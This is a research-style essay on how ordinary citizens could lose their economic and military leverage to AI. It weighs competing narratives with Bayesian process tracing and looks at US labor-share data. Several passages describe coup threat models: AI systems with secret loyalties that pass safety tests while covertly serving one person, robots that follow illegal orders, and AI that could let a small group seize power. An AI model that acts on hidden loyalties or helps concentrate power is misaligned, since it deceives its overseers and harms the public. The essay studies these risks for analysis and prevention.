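# Near-term signs of how citizens might lose leverage to AI: what to watch through 2030

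## What leverage do citizens have, and how might AI take it away?

Citizen leverage is the ability of ordinary people to win concessions because governments or firms need something that those people can withhold. A government needs its population to work, pay taxes, staff the army and the police, and obey most laws without being forced. A firm needs employees, and it often needs a town's consent before it can build. Constitutions and elections matter too, but they stay in force partly because a ruler who ignores them risks losing this cooperation. Since early 2025, several researchers have argued that advanced AI could remove the need for it. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) argues that states and companies would no longer have an incentive to care about regular people. Others who share the worry think it is more important to watch soldiers than workers, and there is a respectable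 case that little will change this decade.

Work is the most visible channel of leverage. A strike costs an employer money every day it lasts, and people with scarce skills can bargain without striking. *The Intelligence Curse* gives the example of Silicon Valley firms that do their engineers' laundry to attract and keep them. Taxes act more slowly. A government that taxes wages and profits collects more when its people are educated and productive, so schools and honest courts partly pay for themselves. Military and police service matters most in a crisis, because a ruler who orders troops to clear a square depends on them to obey. Public obedience is broader and harder to measure, since it includes everyone who might riot or ignore a curfew but hasn't. Residents and local councils can also refuse or delay permission to use the land and electric power that AI companies need for their data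 centers.

A government may make concessions to its citizens even if it needs only one of these things from them. Oman earns most of its income from oil, so its rulers had little need for their people's taxes. Yet under Sultan Qaboos public services grew quickly, and child deaths fell from 159 per thousand live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom *The Intelligence Curse* cites, attribute welfare states of this kind to credible threats of revolt. Qaboos provided public services because he needed his subjects not to rise against him.

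### Four narratives

Jan Kulveit and co-authors published the earliest of the four accounts in January 2025, under the name "gradual disempowerment". In their account, AI replaces people across the economy and the state step by step, and institutions respond less to people as a result. This can happen without anyone seizing power or intending harm, and without a sudden leap in technology. Machines become cheaper or better than people at one task after another, including office work, advising officials, film-making and even companionship. Each firm or ministry that switches has a sensible reason, and those that hold back lose ground to rivals. But governments and markets served people largely because people did the work. As *Position* (2026), a paper in favor of taxing AI use, summarizes the claim, governments that no longer need their citizens' support will respond to them far less.

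Kulveit and co-authors describe people gradually losing influence in the economy, culture and politics, with each loss making the others worse. They don't identify a single event that starts the process, and they propose ways to measure the loss. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how this could happen within government, in a scenario set around 2049. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the work people do.) In the scenario, officials come to see human deliberation as slow and costly, so they delegate more to AI. With less practice, people get worse at judging decisions, and eventually nobody can contest them.

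Tom Davidson, who has done much of the research on AI and coups, disputes this account in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes he labels very rough. He argues that if machines do all the work, the income goes to the humans who own them. Shareholders stay rich, officials keep formal control of the state, and both can ask AI advisers to warn them of trouble. He therefore struggles to see how everybody could lose influence unless the AI systems were misaligned, meaning that they pursued goals their owners did not want. He finds it much easier to believe that most people would lose influence while a small number of owners, executives and officials kept it. The difference hardly matters for citizens' leverage, because ordinary people end up with little to withhold in both cases.

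In the rentier-state narrative, governments come to live on AI profits instead of taxes on workers, and so lose the incentive to serve the population. The term originally described states that live on income from a resource, usually oil. Drago and Laine begin the story inside large companies, with a process they call "pyramid replacement". A company stops hiring juniors because an AI system does their tasks for a fraction of the salary. As better systems arrive, it also stops hiring one level higher. Managers then lay people off during a recession or a bad quarter, and the process moves up the hierarchy until only the top executives remain. In the most speculative stage, a few firms replace even them. Drago and Laine expect this to happen first in white-collar work, with physical work lasting longer because robots lag behind software.

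*The Intelligence Curse* argues that state revenue would follow profits, coming less from income tax and more from taxes on companies that make or use AI. Spending on schools would then bring the treasury no return, since the pupils would not earn taxable wages, and people without wages would have little economic power to back their demands. The effects should therefore appear first in entry-level hiring, then in employment more widely, then in the tax base, and then in public services.

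Drago and Laine offer a test for the shift in revenue. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5% of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. They would say the curse is taking hold when the mix starts to resemble that of Saudi Arabia, which gets 75% of its revenue from oil, or Norway, which gets about 30%. But Norway is rich, democratic and generous to its citizens, which Drago and Laine credit to the strong institutions it had before it found oil. A change in the revenue mix therefore can't by itself show that citizens have lost anything. Drago and Laine also do not think the outcome is inevitable, and they name many things that could slow it down, including regulation, unions and skeptical managers.

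The automated-force and exclusive-access narratives both come from *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), a report by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organization Forethought. The report treats the two as separate risk factors. It adds a danger that can contribute to either one, "secret loyalties", in which somebody builds an AI system that passes its safety tests but covertly serves one person.

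In the automated-force narrative, machines replace the soldiers and police whose refusal could stop a ruler, so a small group can seize or keep power. Even dictators rely on other people today, and Forethought regards human reluctance to follow illegal orders as a crucial check on their power. In one of Forethought's scenarios, tension rises between two countries and military officials rush to buy AI-controlled robots. The head of state insists that the robots should obey him as commander-in-chief. Developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first, so in some circumstances the robots will carry out an illegal order. The group doesn't need to automate the whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept everyone else from intervening.

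That order of events is close to the reverse of Drago and Laine's. Soldiers lose their veto first, perhaps while most people still have jobs, and citizens lose their economic leverage afterwards. If the population strikes against the new regime, AI workers can take the strikers' places, and the ruler can eventually replace even the supporters who helped him take power. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has similar fears. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he writes that current autocracies can only be as repressive as the people who carry out their orders will tolerate. His main fear about autonomous weapons is that there will be too few "fingers on the button", so that a handful of people could operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.

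In the exclusive-access narrative, a few people in firms or governments gain power because they use far stronger AI than anyone else. Two terms help describe this gap. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. An open-weight model is one whose maker publishes its parameters (the numbers that training produces), so anyone with enough hardware can run it.

Forethought expects fewer projects to have the most capable AI, and fewer people within those projects to have access to it. Cost will leave fewer projects able to compete, since a 2024 estimate put the largest training run at over a billion dollars by the start of 2027. A project whose AI can do AI research may also get far ahead of its competitors. Staff already use new models months before the public does. Executives could demand unrestricted and unmonitored use for themselves, and once AI does the research,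 they no longer need the human researchers who have access now and might blow the whistle.

People with this advantage could hack a country's autonomous weapons or secretly design better ones. They could also use AI to win elections, find loopholes in the constitution and flood the country with propaganda. Those political methods require neither a robot army nor mass unemployment, so citizens could lose a great deal of influence in a year when the labor statistics looked normal.

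### Which dependence fails first

These accounts could come true together. *Position* links gradual displacement to the rentier state. As AI displaces workers, governments turn to taxing AI capital and gradually lose their reason to look after citizens, so the paper recommends putting the tax into law before that happens. Forethought lists the same loss of dependence on taxpayers among the conditions that would weaken resistance to a coup. It also expects exclusive access to AI to make automated force easier to obtain, since a head of state could ask a superhuman political adviser how to get loyal machines into the army. Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, accepts that power could become concentrated by the economic route, though he calls it importantly different from a coup and thinks a coup would concentrate power further.

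The remaining dispute is mostly about the order of events, which depends on how AI progress unfolds. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine expect AI to replace labor before it has its other transformational effects. They think progress will speed up continuously, robotics will hold back the physical economy, and several competitors will stay in the race. Davidson and co-authors take more seriously a feedback loop in which AI improves AI. Skills in weapons design, hacking, strategy and persuasion might then all appear at around the same time, and the first project to develop them might be the only one that has them. The job market would give years of warning in Drago and Laine's scenario, but it may give almost none in the one Davidson and co-authors describe, where military purchasing and the terms on which AI companies release their models would be more useful warning signs.

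### The case for continuity

The continuity baseline is the rival hypothesis that citizens keep their leverage through 2030 and that the signs change for ordinary reasons, such as a recession or a new tax law. Its best argument is that votes, courts and property rights do not depend on labor being scarce. Retired people earn no wages, yet they vote, sue and live on pensions and dividends, and few politicians dare to ignore them. Drago and Laine accept part of this argument. In *The Intelligence Curse*, they write that the powerful care about ordinary people because ordinary people bring in money and can remove them from power by voting or revolt. If people lose their wages, only the first of these reasons disappears.

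Davidson adds that governments could tax AI income at more than 50% and give the proceeds to people, and that a problem that develops slowly leaves time to understand it and respond. He does not apply the second point to coups, where it may be too late to act by the time the danger is clear.

The labor market might also hold up. Transformer's *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* describes a model by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which wages can rise forever if automation is slow enough. Wages collapse if the tasks people can do are limited in complexity and machines come to do them all. Widespread AI adoption by 2030 would be compatible with wages continuing to rise.

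Defenders of these narratives have replies of uneven strength. One is that people can keep a right on paper after losing the influence behind it. In the scenario of *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, people still vote, but the real decisions are made elsewhere. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly distinguishes formal authority from the practical ability to shape goals, challenge decisions and change how AI operates, though it allows that dependence on AI need not end in disempowerment. But if elections can go on as usual while influence disappears, defenders have to look for the loss in what governments actually concede, which is much harder to count than elections.

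David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, compared future property owners to monarchs in an interview with Wilbin. Kings once owned everything in principle, but they ended up as figureheads with a small share of the wealth. People who nominally own a machine economy hundreds or thousands of times larger than today's, but produce nothing and decide nothing in it, might find that their claims count for as little. Duvenaud says this isn't inevitable, partly because keeping humans alive would be so cheap. The comparison is also imperfect because Charles I and Louis XVI were overthrown and executed by opponents whose leverage came from being able to raise armies, rather than gradually becoming irrelevant.

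Forethought has a better answer, at least for courts and elections, because these institutions need people to carry out their decisions. Government employees can refuse or expose an order they think illegitimate, and Forethought is especially worried about replacing them with AI in bodies that exist to check the executive, such as electoral commissions. Likewise, a court's ruling against a president has force only if officials and police act on it, and an administration staffed by AI systems loyal to the president would not. Amodei similarly argues that democracy ultimately depends on the population being needed to run the economy.

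Revolt worked in Oman, but Drago and Laine doubt that citizens could rely on it either. In *The Intelligence Curse*, they point out that a ruler who buys off an uprising can always go back to repression, and AI could help him spot a plot early and defeat an armed uprising with cheap drones.

More generally, *The Intelligence Curse* concedes that institutions and cultures have a lot of inertia, but argues that material incentives shape societies in the long run. In its example, bronze was scarce, so it armed a small elite in chariots who dominated everyone else, while iron could arm whole armies of foot soldiers, and power and wealth became less concentrated. Even if this history is right, we can't infer much about 2030 from an argument about the long run. A country whose citizens kept all their leverage until 2030 and lost it by 2045 would fit both the rentier-state and the gradual displacement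 narratives. Four years with no loss of leverage would be evidence only against the versions in which AI moves fastest.

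## When does an observation favor one narrative over another?

An observation supports a hypothesis over a rival only to the extent that it is less likely under the rival. The likelihood ratio measures this by dividing the observation's probability under the hypothesis by its probability under the rival. For example, a government might come to collect a tenth of its revenue from a handful of AI firms and their staff. If, to use invented numbers, the probability of this by 2030 is 50% under the rentier-state narrative and 30% under the continuity baseline, since a stock boom could have the same effect, then the likelihood ratio is 5 to 3, or about 1.7.

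Bayes' rule turns that ratio into a change of opinion. In its odds form, it reads:

*odds after the observation = odds before the observation × likelihood ratio*

Someone who began with even odds between these two hypotheses would end at 5 to 3, or a 62.5% probability for the rentier state. A skeptic who began at 1 to 4 would end at 5 to 12, or about 29%. They still disagree, although the evidence has multiplied both people's odds by 5/3. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, suggest as one option publishing the ratios and letting readers supply their own starting odds.

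Estimating the two probabilities is the hard part. Fairfield and Charman recommend imagining that each hypothesis is true in turn and asking how surprising the observation would be. This works only if the rival hypothesis is specific. In their example, detectives find a suspect's glove at a murder scene. The glove is much stronger evidence if the only other suspect is a total stranger than if it is a bitter ex-spouse who could have planted it. Likewise, a fall in the labor share looks like strong evidence of displacement when the rival is a baseline in which nothing else happens, but much weaker evidence when the baseline allows for recessions.

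It also helps if the hypotheses exclude one another, but the four narratives overlap as originally written. Fairfield and Charman split overlapping explanations into separate hypotheses, such as "both causes, but mostly this one". For citizen leverage, the simplest way to separate the narratives is by which dependence fails first. If wages collapse in 2029 and robot soldiers arrive in 2034, that history counts as the rentier-state narrative, even though it ends with an automated army.

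Some of the most alarming signs do little to help us choose among the narratives. An AI model that could do a month of skilled office work without help would frighten many people, but all four narratives predict such models. The likelihood ratio between any two narratives is therefore close to 1, and the odds barely change. Growing concentration of power is also weak evidence by itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* cautions that concentration alone does not establish permanent disempowerment, because someone would also have to explain why the available ways of correcting it fail. A record stock price for an AI company is therefore less informative than a court ruling that the company ignores without consequences.

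Evidence can count against a narrative that it seems to fit. Suppose a government taxes AI profits and sends every citizen a large check. This is arguably more likely under the continuity baseline, where voters can still demand a share of the money, than under the rentier-state narrative, even though rentier states sometimes treat their people generously. If so, the checks should make the rentier-state narrative less credible.

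### Four kinds of test

Political scientists use process tracing to judge explanations of a single case from evidence within that case. It suits this subject because citizens have not yet lost their leverage to AI in any country, so there are no past cases to average. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) describes four tests, which differ in how much passing strengthens a hypothesis and how much failing weakens it.

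A straw-in-the-wind test gives weak evidence either way. For example, a bank might announce that it has cut 2,000 junior jobs because of AI. That fits the rentier-state narrative, but an executive who had hired too many people might tell investors the same thing. Fairfield and Charman advise treating testimony as evidence that a person made a claim, and asking how likely that person would be to make it under each hypothesis. The bank's executive would be fairly likely to make this claim under both.

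Failing a hoop test seriously weakens a narrative, but passing one adds little support. If the rentier-state narrative is right, taxes on wages should provide a shrinking share of revenue as AI profits grow. If AI profits multiplied for years in a country and wage taxes still provided the same share, that would be strong evidence against the narrative. If the share did shrink, the cause might instead be a cut in wage taxes.

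In a smoking-gun test, by contrast, finding the evidence matters much more than failing to find it. A leaked contract requiring armed robots to obey even illegal orders from the head of state would be strong evidence for the automated-force narrative. Not finding one would hardly matter, because governments keep such contracts secret. Bennett (2014), in *Process Tracing with Bayes*, gives illustrative numbers for such a test. He starts with 40% confidence in a hypothesis and assumes that the evidence has a 20% chance of turning up if the hypothesis is true and a 5% chance if it is false, a likelihood ratio of 4. Finding the evidence raises confidence to 73%, while failing to find it lowers confidence only to 36%.

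A doubly decisive test settles the matter whichever way it comes out. The best candidate is a mutiny in which soldiers and police refuse to clear a crowd from the capital of a country whose ruler owns thousands of armed robots. If the robots clear the streets and he stays in power, the automated-force narrative has come true there. If he falls, he still needed human enforcers. Researchers can't arrange this test, and its result would come too late to serve as a warning.

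These categories are approximate. Bennett once called passing a hoop test "necessary" and passing a smoking-gun test "sufficient", but he later withdrew both words because measurements can be wrong and a better explanation may always turn up. Fairfield and Charman would drop the categories and measure the strength of the evidence instead. They use decibels, calculated as ten times the base-10 logarithm of the likelihood ratio, and regard about 30 decibels, a ratio of 1,000 to 1, as decisive. Bennett's smoking gun scores only 6 decibels. The categories are still useful for deciding in advance whether finding a sign, or failing to find it, should change anyone's mind.

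### What each narrative predicts

*Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, a guide for analysts, recommends drawing a matrix with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. The analyst then assesses how well each item of evidence helps tell the hypotheses apart, which the guide calls "diagnosticity". Drago and Laine themselves set out the order of events for the rentier state, but most of the other predictions for citizen leverage are inferences from how each narrative works.

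| Sign | Gradual displacement | Rentier state | Automated force | Exclusive access | Continuity baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry-level office hiring | Falls early, alongside other signs | Falls first | No early change | No early change | Follows the business cycle |
| Labor share | Falls slowly | Falls after hiring does | Falls late | Falls late, perhaps suddenly | No lasting AI-driven fall |
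| Revenue concentration | Rises slowly | Rises after the labor share falls | Rises late | Rises late | Rises and falls with profits and share prices |
| Ordinary households' share of stocks | Falls slowly | Falls after wages do | No early change | No early change | No lasting trend |
| Enforcer independence | Rises slowly | Rises late | Rises first | Rises late, perhaps suddenly | Rises little; people can still refuse |
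| Success of strikes | Falls slowly | Falls after hiring does | Falls after force is automated | Falls late, perhaps suddenly | No lasting trend |
| Success of protests | Falls slowly | Falls late | Falls soon after force is automated | Falls late | No lasting trend |
| Success of data-center opposition | Falls slowly | Falls once revenue depends on AI | Falls late | Falls late | Varies with local politics |
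| Gap between the strongest AI and what the public can use | May stay small | Stays small at first | May stay small | Widens first | Opens and closes with new releases |

A falling labor share would help separate the two economic narratives from the two about seizing power, but would do little to separate the economic narratives from each other. To tell those two apart, an analyst would need to know whether hiring fell well before everything else or many things declined together. Strikes fail under all four narratives, but at different times.

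This is why the order of events is more informative than how far each sign has moved. Any of the four narratives could lead to a country whose government needs neither workers nor soldiers in 2045, so that outcome alone would be very weak evidence for any one of them. It would be stronger evidence for the automated-force narrative if the army had replaced its soldiers while employers were still short of workers, and for the rentier-state narrative if wages had collapsed while the army was still struggling to recruit.

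The order of events can be quite good evidence for one narrative over another and still be poor evidence that any of them is happening. Suppose, using invented numbers, that automated force arriving before mass displacement has a 60% probability under the automated-force narrative and 15% under the rentier-state narrative. The likelihood ratio is 4. But the same sequence could also occur under the continuity baseline, because a country at war might buy robots during a labor shortage while its citizens' votes and strikes mattered as much as ever. If the sequence has a 50% probability under the baseline, the ratio between automated force and continuity is only 1.2.

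Collier also stresses sequence, and points out that establishing it depends on describing each moment properly. Finding out whether the need for soldiers fell before the need for workers requires decent measurements of both at several dates. When Fairfield and Charman say that the order of evidence makes no difference, they mean the order in which an analyst considers it. The conclusion should depend on whether the robots came before the layoffs, but not on which the analyst read about first.

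### When three signs are really one

Return to the invented observation with a ratio of 5 to 3, and add two more signs of the same strength. AI firms now make up a larger part of the stock market, and the richest households own a larger part of the national wealth. Each sign, taken alone, has a probability of 50% under the rentier-state narrative and 30% under continuity. If the three were independent, their ratios would multiply:

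*5/3 × 5/3 × 5/3 = 125/27, or about 4.6*

Someone who began with even odds would now be 82% confident in the rentier state.

But suppose that an AI stock boom drives all three signs. Rising share prices make the firms a larger part of the market, bring in more tax on capital gains and stock pay, and enrich the households that own the most shares. Once an analyst has seen one sign, the other two are to be expected under either hypothesis. Each of those has a ratio of 1, so the total stays at about 1.7 and confidence should stop at 62.5%. *Bayes Factors* (Kass and Raftery, 1995) proposes a scale on which a ratio between 1 and 3 is "not worth more than a bare mention" and one between 3 and 20 is positive evidence, so counting the boom three times is enough to move the evidence up a category.

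The correct method is to ask how likely each new sign is given both the hypothesis and the signs already counted. For three signs, the probability under a hypothesis H is:

*P(E1, E2, E3 | H) = P(E1 | H) × P(E2 | E1, H) × P(E3 | E1, E2, H)*

Signs can be partly dependent on each other. If, once the first sign is known, each of the two later signs has a probability of 95% under the rentier-state narrative and 90% under continuity, the combined ratio for all three signs is about 1.9. Fairfield and Charman warn that signs may also depend on each other under one hypothesis but not under another.

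That possibility makes a stock market crash more informative than another year of boom. If share prices explain everything, as one version of the continuity narrative holds, revenue concentration should fall when prices do. If it kept rising through the crash because AI profits had replaced wages as the tax base, we would finally learn something from the revenue sign that we could not learn from the stock market.

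Weak signs can add up if they are independent. Bennett compares them to coin tosses, where one head means nothing but a large excess of heads over many tosses suggests a biased coin. If each sign favored one narrative by 5 to 3, it would take 14 independent signs to reach Fairfield and Charman's 30 decibels. Stock market data won't provide 14 independent signs, so it makes more sense to combine different kinds of records, such as payrolls, military contracts and the terms on which companies release their models.

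### Lags, revisions and thresholds

A defense ministry may announce an order for robots years before any unit can use them, while tax data appear only after firms and workers have earned the income. An analyst who orders events by publication date could easily get the sequence backwards. For enforcer independence, the relevant date is when a force can operate without its soldiers' consent, which may be long after the ministry signs the contract. A flat reading from a slow series also offers little reassurance, because it is consistent with every hypothesis until the data catch up.

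Statistical agencies also revise their figures. Fairfield and Charman's rule about testimony was meant for people, but it also applies to statistics. The evidence is that an agency's first estimate put the labor share at a certain level, which remains true whatever the agency publishes later. If revisions are often as large as half a percentage point, a first estimate showing a fall of half a point has a ratio close to 1. Once published, the revised figure should replace the first estimate. Counting both would repeat the mistake of the stock boom, because the two figures come largely from the same data.

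"The labor share is falling" is too vague to have a probability, unlike "the official labor share will be at least two points lower at the end of 2029 than at the end of 2025." Writing down the threshold beforehand also makes it harder to pick whichever numbers look worst. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the nine signs in the table has a 10% chance of jumping in a given year for ordinary reasons. If the signs are independent, the chance that at least one jumps is 61%, so a person who chooses the important sign afterwards would find something to worry about in most years. A determined skeptic can likewise find an ordinary explanation for almost any number, so defenders of the continuity baseline should also say in advance what would count against it.

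In principle, a perfect reasoner wouldn't need to fix thresholds in advance. Collier's 2019 addendum to his article notes that Fairfield and Charman later used Bayesian tools to justify moving back and forth between evidence and hypotheses. But they require an analyst who adds a new hypothesis to start again and assign new prior probabilities to the whole set. Few people will do that calmly after a frightening news story, so fixing thresholds in advance is a sensible precaution.

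Bennett offers a check for anyone who has already changed their mind. Going from 40% to 95% confidence in a narrative requires evidence with a likelihood ratio of just over 28, so the person should be able to explain why the news was about 28 times as likely if the narrative was true as if it was false.

Other researchers object that putting numbers on such judgments creates false precision, and Fairfield and Charman concede that the numbers are partly arbitrary. The numbers are most useful for locating a disagreement. Two people arguing about revenue concentration may find that they both accept the 50% estimate under the rentier state narrative and disagree only about the 30% estimate under continuity. They can then look at how often past stock booms made governments depend on a few firms.

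### Could leverage vanish before any sign moves?

The most serious objection to watching for signs is that citizens could lose their leverage first. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain how a minority of an army can take over a country. The plotters need to convince the rest of the army that the coup has already succeeded, so they seize the radio stations and announce that the generals support them. If nobody contradicts them, opponents who might have won together each decide not to resist.

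Davidson thinks a small share of a military's AI systems could do the same. He thinks 10% would be enough if they were secretly loyal to one person and the other 90% were built to do nothing during a constitutional crisis. Before the crisis, an observer counting disloyal systems would find none.

An economic lead could also look harmless for a long time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers two economies on the same growth path, with one slightly ahead. If the follower's size at time *t* is *e* raised to the power *tⁿ*, the leader's is *e* raised to the power *(t + c)ⁿ*, where *c* is its head start. With ordinary exponential growth (*n* = 1), the leader always stays the same multiple ahead. When the growth rate rises over time (*n* greater than 1), the multiple keeps rising too. With *n* = 2 and a head start of 0.1, the leader is 23% larger at time 1, 2.7 times as large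 at time 5 and 7.5 times as large at time 10. A threshold based on the gap at time 1 would give little indication of how large the gap would become.

Leverage is also hard to observe because people can have it for years without using it. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that handed back power after discontent spread through much of society. The country needed those people's cooperation to function, but this became obvious only when they withheld it. If AI could have replaced them, their leverage would have been gone before the protests began, and statistics on past protests would not have shown the loss.

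A quiet year is weak evidence against the fastest and most secretive scenarios. If, to use invented numbers, a quiet year were 90% likely under continuity and 80% likely under a hidden plot, it would favor continuity by only 9 to 8. It would still favor continuity, so nobody can reasonably cite the quiet as proof of a plot. For these scenarios, it is better to watch the conditions a plot would require, such as who can give orders to military AI and whether independent inspectors can check it for hidden loyalties.

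The objection has less force against what Davidson calls an executive coup, in which an elected leader removes the checks on his own power. Davidson considers this the more plausible kind of coup in a mature democracy, and thinks AI would make it more plausible still. His example is Venezuela, where the process took years and repeated struggles with opponents. A leader who took this route would have to fill courts and legislatures with loyalists, and this would be visible long before he could do without human soldiers.

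## Is labor's share of income falling because of AI?

Workers in US businesses receive about 53% of the value of what those businesses produce, the lowest share on record. AI has probably caused little of the decline so far. The share began falling decades before current AI existed, and tariffs and a jump in prices may explain much of the latest drop. There is better evidence that AI is making it harder for young people to find their first office job, although remote work is a serious rival explanation.

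### How statisticians measure it

The labor share is workers' compensation divided by the value of output, both in current dollars. If businesses produce $100 of goods and services, not counting what they buy from one another, and pay $53 in compensation, the labor share is 53%. The other $47 covers profits, interest, rent, taxes on production and wear on equipment.

The US labor share was 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). It was about 65% in the early 1950s, according to Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), the research arm of a job-search site. The series covers nonfarm businesses, which produce about 76% of gross domestic product (GDP), and leaves out government, nonprofits and households. It counts benefits as well as wages, and includes chief executives' salaries.

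Self-employed people's income is hard to divide between labor and capital. A plumber's income, for example, is partly pay for his work and partly a return on his van and tools. The bureau assumes his work earns the same per hour as that of employees in his sector. This could hide some effects of AI. If freelance illustrators had to halve their rates to compete with image generators, the bureau would still credit them with an employee's hourly pay.

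Depreciation matters more. The bureau's measure of output comes from GDP, which doesn't subtract the value that equipment and software lose as they wear out during the year. Nobody can spend that part as income, because it only replaces what was lost. Suppose output is 100, compensation is 53 and depreciation is 15. Workers receive 53% of gross output, but 62% of the 85 left after depreciation. If firms then buy AI chips that wear out quickly, depreciation might rise to 18 and compensation fall to 51. The official share would drop by two percentage points, while workers would still receive 62% of net output.

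The national accounts generally count stock pay as wages when it becomes taxable as wages, for example when an employee's shares vest. A boom in AI stocks can therefore raise labor's share of income through large payouts to a few thousand engineers, even if other workers' share is shrinking.

### A record low that keeps moving

In January 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics put the labor share for the third quarter of 2025 at 53.8%, then a record low, the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah reported. In May the bureau announced another record low, 54.1% for the first quarter of 2026. That could be a record because the bureau had revised the earlier 53.8% upward, as it told Talking Points Memo, a US news site. In August the bureau published 52.9% for the second quarter. UA.News' *Labor's share of US economic output falls to record 52.8%* (2026), which relays a Fortune report, gives a slightly lower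 figure for the same quarter. In November the bureau called 53.0% the lowest ever.

It could do so only because it had raised the second-quarter figure again. The November release does not print the new number, but its indexes imply one. The labor share moves in proportion to unit labor costs (compensation per unit of output) divided by the price of output, so the second quarter works out as:

*53.0 × (124.6 ÷ 132.0) ÷ (124.4 ÷ 132.7) = about 53.4%*

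The same calculation works for earlier quarters.

| Quarter | First estimate | Later estimates | Implied by the November 2026 indexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 53.8% | 54.1% or higher by May 2026 | 53.9% |
| Q1 2026 | 54.1% | 53.7%, then 53.6% | 54.0% |
| Q2 2026 | 52.9% | 52.8% | 53.4% |
| Q3 2026 | 53.0% | Revision due December 8, 2026 | 53.0% |

The 53.7% comes from Daily Sabah (2026), a Turkish newspaper, and the 53.6% from UA.News. At the start of December 2026, 53.0% was still a first estimate. Revisions have moved the second-quarter figure by half a point since August, which is more than the share fell between the second and third quarters. In the November data, the "record" low of May 2026 was not a record, because the share was slightly lower in the third quarter of 2025. One of these announcements is therefore not enough reason to change one's mind about AI. The drop of about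 12 points since the early 1950s is far too large for revisions to remove.

### A decline older than current AI

Most of that drop happened before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, report that the US labor share fell from 67.8% in 1987 to 58.4% in 2019, or about 0.3 percentage points a year. Their measure gives higher levels than the bureau's headline series. The economist Loukas Karabarbounis writes that by 2022 the share was at its lowest since the Great Depression (abstract quoted in Jayakumar, 2026, *Capital versus Labor Share of Income*).

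Economists have proposed many causes for the fall in labor's share. Autor and Kausik list the leading ones, which overlap and don't depend on language models. They include older kinds of automation and the growing market power of large firms. If customers move to companies that earn high profits with few employees, the national share falls even if no company changes how it pays people. Globalization also let manufacturers move well-paid work abroad, and weaker unions won smaller raises. An aging workforce may also have contributed.

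International comparisons also suggest that technology doesn't fully explain the decline. Autor and Kausik pooled data from eleven other rich economies, including Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom. The average labor share in those countries rose by about 0.06% a year between 1995 and 2021, whereas the US share fell by about 0.1% a year between 1954 and 2019, even though computers and industrial robots reached all of these countries. Karabarbounis finds declines outside the United States, but the results depend heavily on which countries and years are included. These comparisons end too early to show the effects of current AI.

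If AI were now an important cause, the US decline should have sped up. The November indexes imply that labor's annual average share fell by about 0.3 points between 2024 and 2025, the same pace as before 2019. The share then fell by about 1.1 points between the end of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, and more than half of that drop came in the second quarter of 2026.

That quarter was unusual because the price of business output rose at an annual rate of 7%, while compensation per unit of output rose at only 1.9%. Talking Points Memo reported in May that the war in Iran had pushed oil and gas prices to their highest levels in years. Higher energy prices raise producers' revenue immediately, but wages adjust more slowly. If this explains the drop, the labor share should partly recover as pay catches up with prices.

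Tariffs also distort labor's measured share. Customs duties count as part of the value of output, but they go to the government rather than to workers or owners. If compensation is 54 and output is 100, new duties that add 1 to output lower labor's share from 54% to about 53.5% without making owners any richer. Joel Prakken, a former chief US economist at S&P Global, argues that labor's share, when "correctly measured" to account for the duties, has not declined at all since ChatGPT appeared. He acknowledges that AI may have affected particular industries, that effects may take longer to appear, and that the data may be revised.

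William Beach, a former head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, told Talking Points Memo that another cause might be immigration policy, which he said had halved the growth of the labor force and so slowed the growth of total compensation. The labor historian Joseph McCartin replied, correctly, that fewer workers also means less output. Beach's explanation therefore works only if output fell by less than pay did, for example because machines kept running.

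The business cycle may explain more of the decline than AI does. The labor share jumped in 2020, at the height of the pandemic, and has trended downward since. According to S&P Global (2026), New York Fed economists found that this decline resembles those around earlier recessions.

### Has it fallen further where firms use more AI?

Labor's share of national income can fall because industries that pay workers a smaller share of their output grow, or because industries stay the same size but each pays out a smaller share. Suppose software companies pay out 40% of their output to workers and hospitals pay out 70%. If each produces half of the economy's output, the national share is 55%. If software grows to 60% of the economy, the national share drops to 52%, even though every employer pays out the same share as before. An AI boom could cause either kind of fall, by enlarging industries that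 employ few people or by replacing workers within industries.

In June 2026, economists at the New York Fed attributed the decline in labor's share since the pandemic to the same changes within industries that drove earlier falls, S&P Global reports. They published the analysis on the bank's blog, Liberty Street Economics. Richard Audoly, one of the economists, said the labor share appears to be coming down "across all industries". This counts against AI as the main cause, because a technology that is best at writing, coding and office work should have affected software and finance well before construction, but it does not rule out a smaller effect. A sharper test would check whether the labor share has fallen furthest in the industries that use AI most, in several countries and after adjusting for tariffs.

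If AI were letting firms produce the same output with fewer people and little extra equipment, total factor productivity growth, the part of output growth that extra labor and capital can't explain, should be speeding up. Instead, it slowed from 1.5% in 2024 to 0.8% in 2025, according to Indeed Hiring Lab. Firms were spending heavily on software and AI, and that spending accounted for more of the growth in output per worker. For now, AI seems more likely to be lowering the official labor share through investment and depreciation than through mass replacement of workers.

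### The young workers who aren't getting hired

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that AI is displacing workers. It uses payroll records from ADP, which processes wages for other employers. The main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees each month. The paper ranks occupations by how susceptible their tasks are to automation by language models, using ratings produced with GPT-4, and divides the ranking into fifths.

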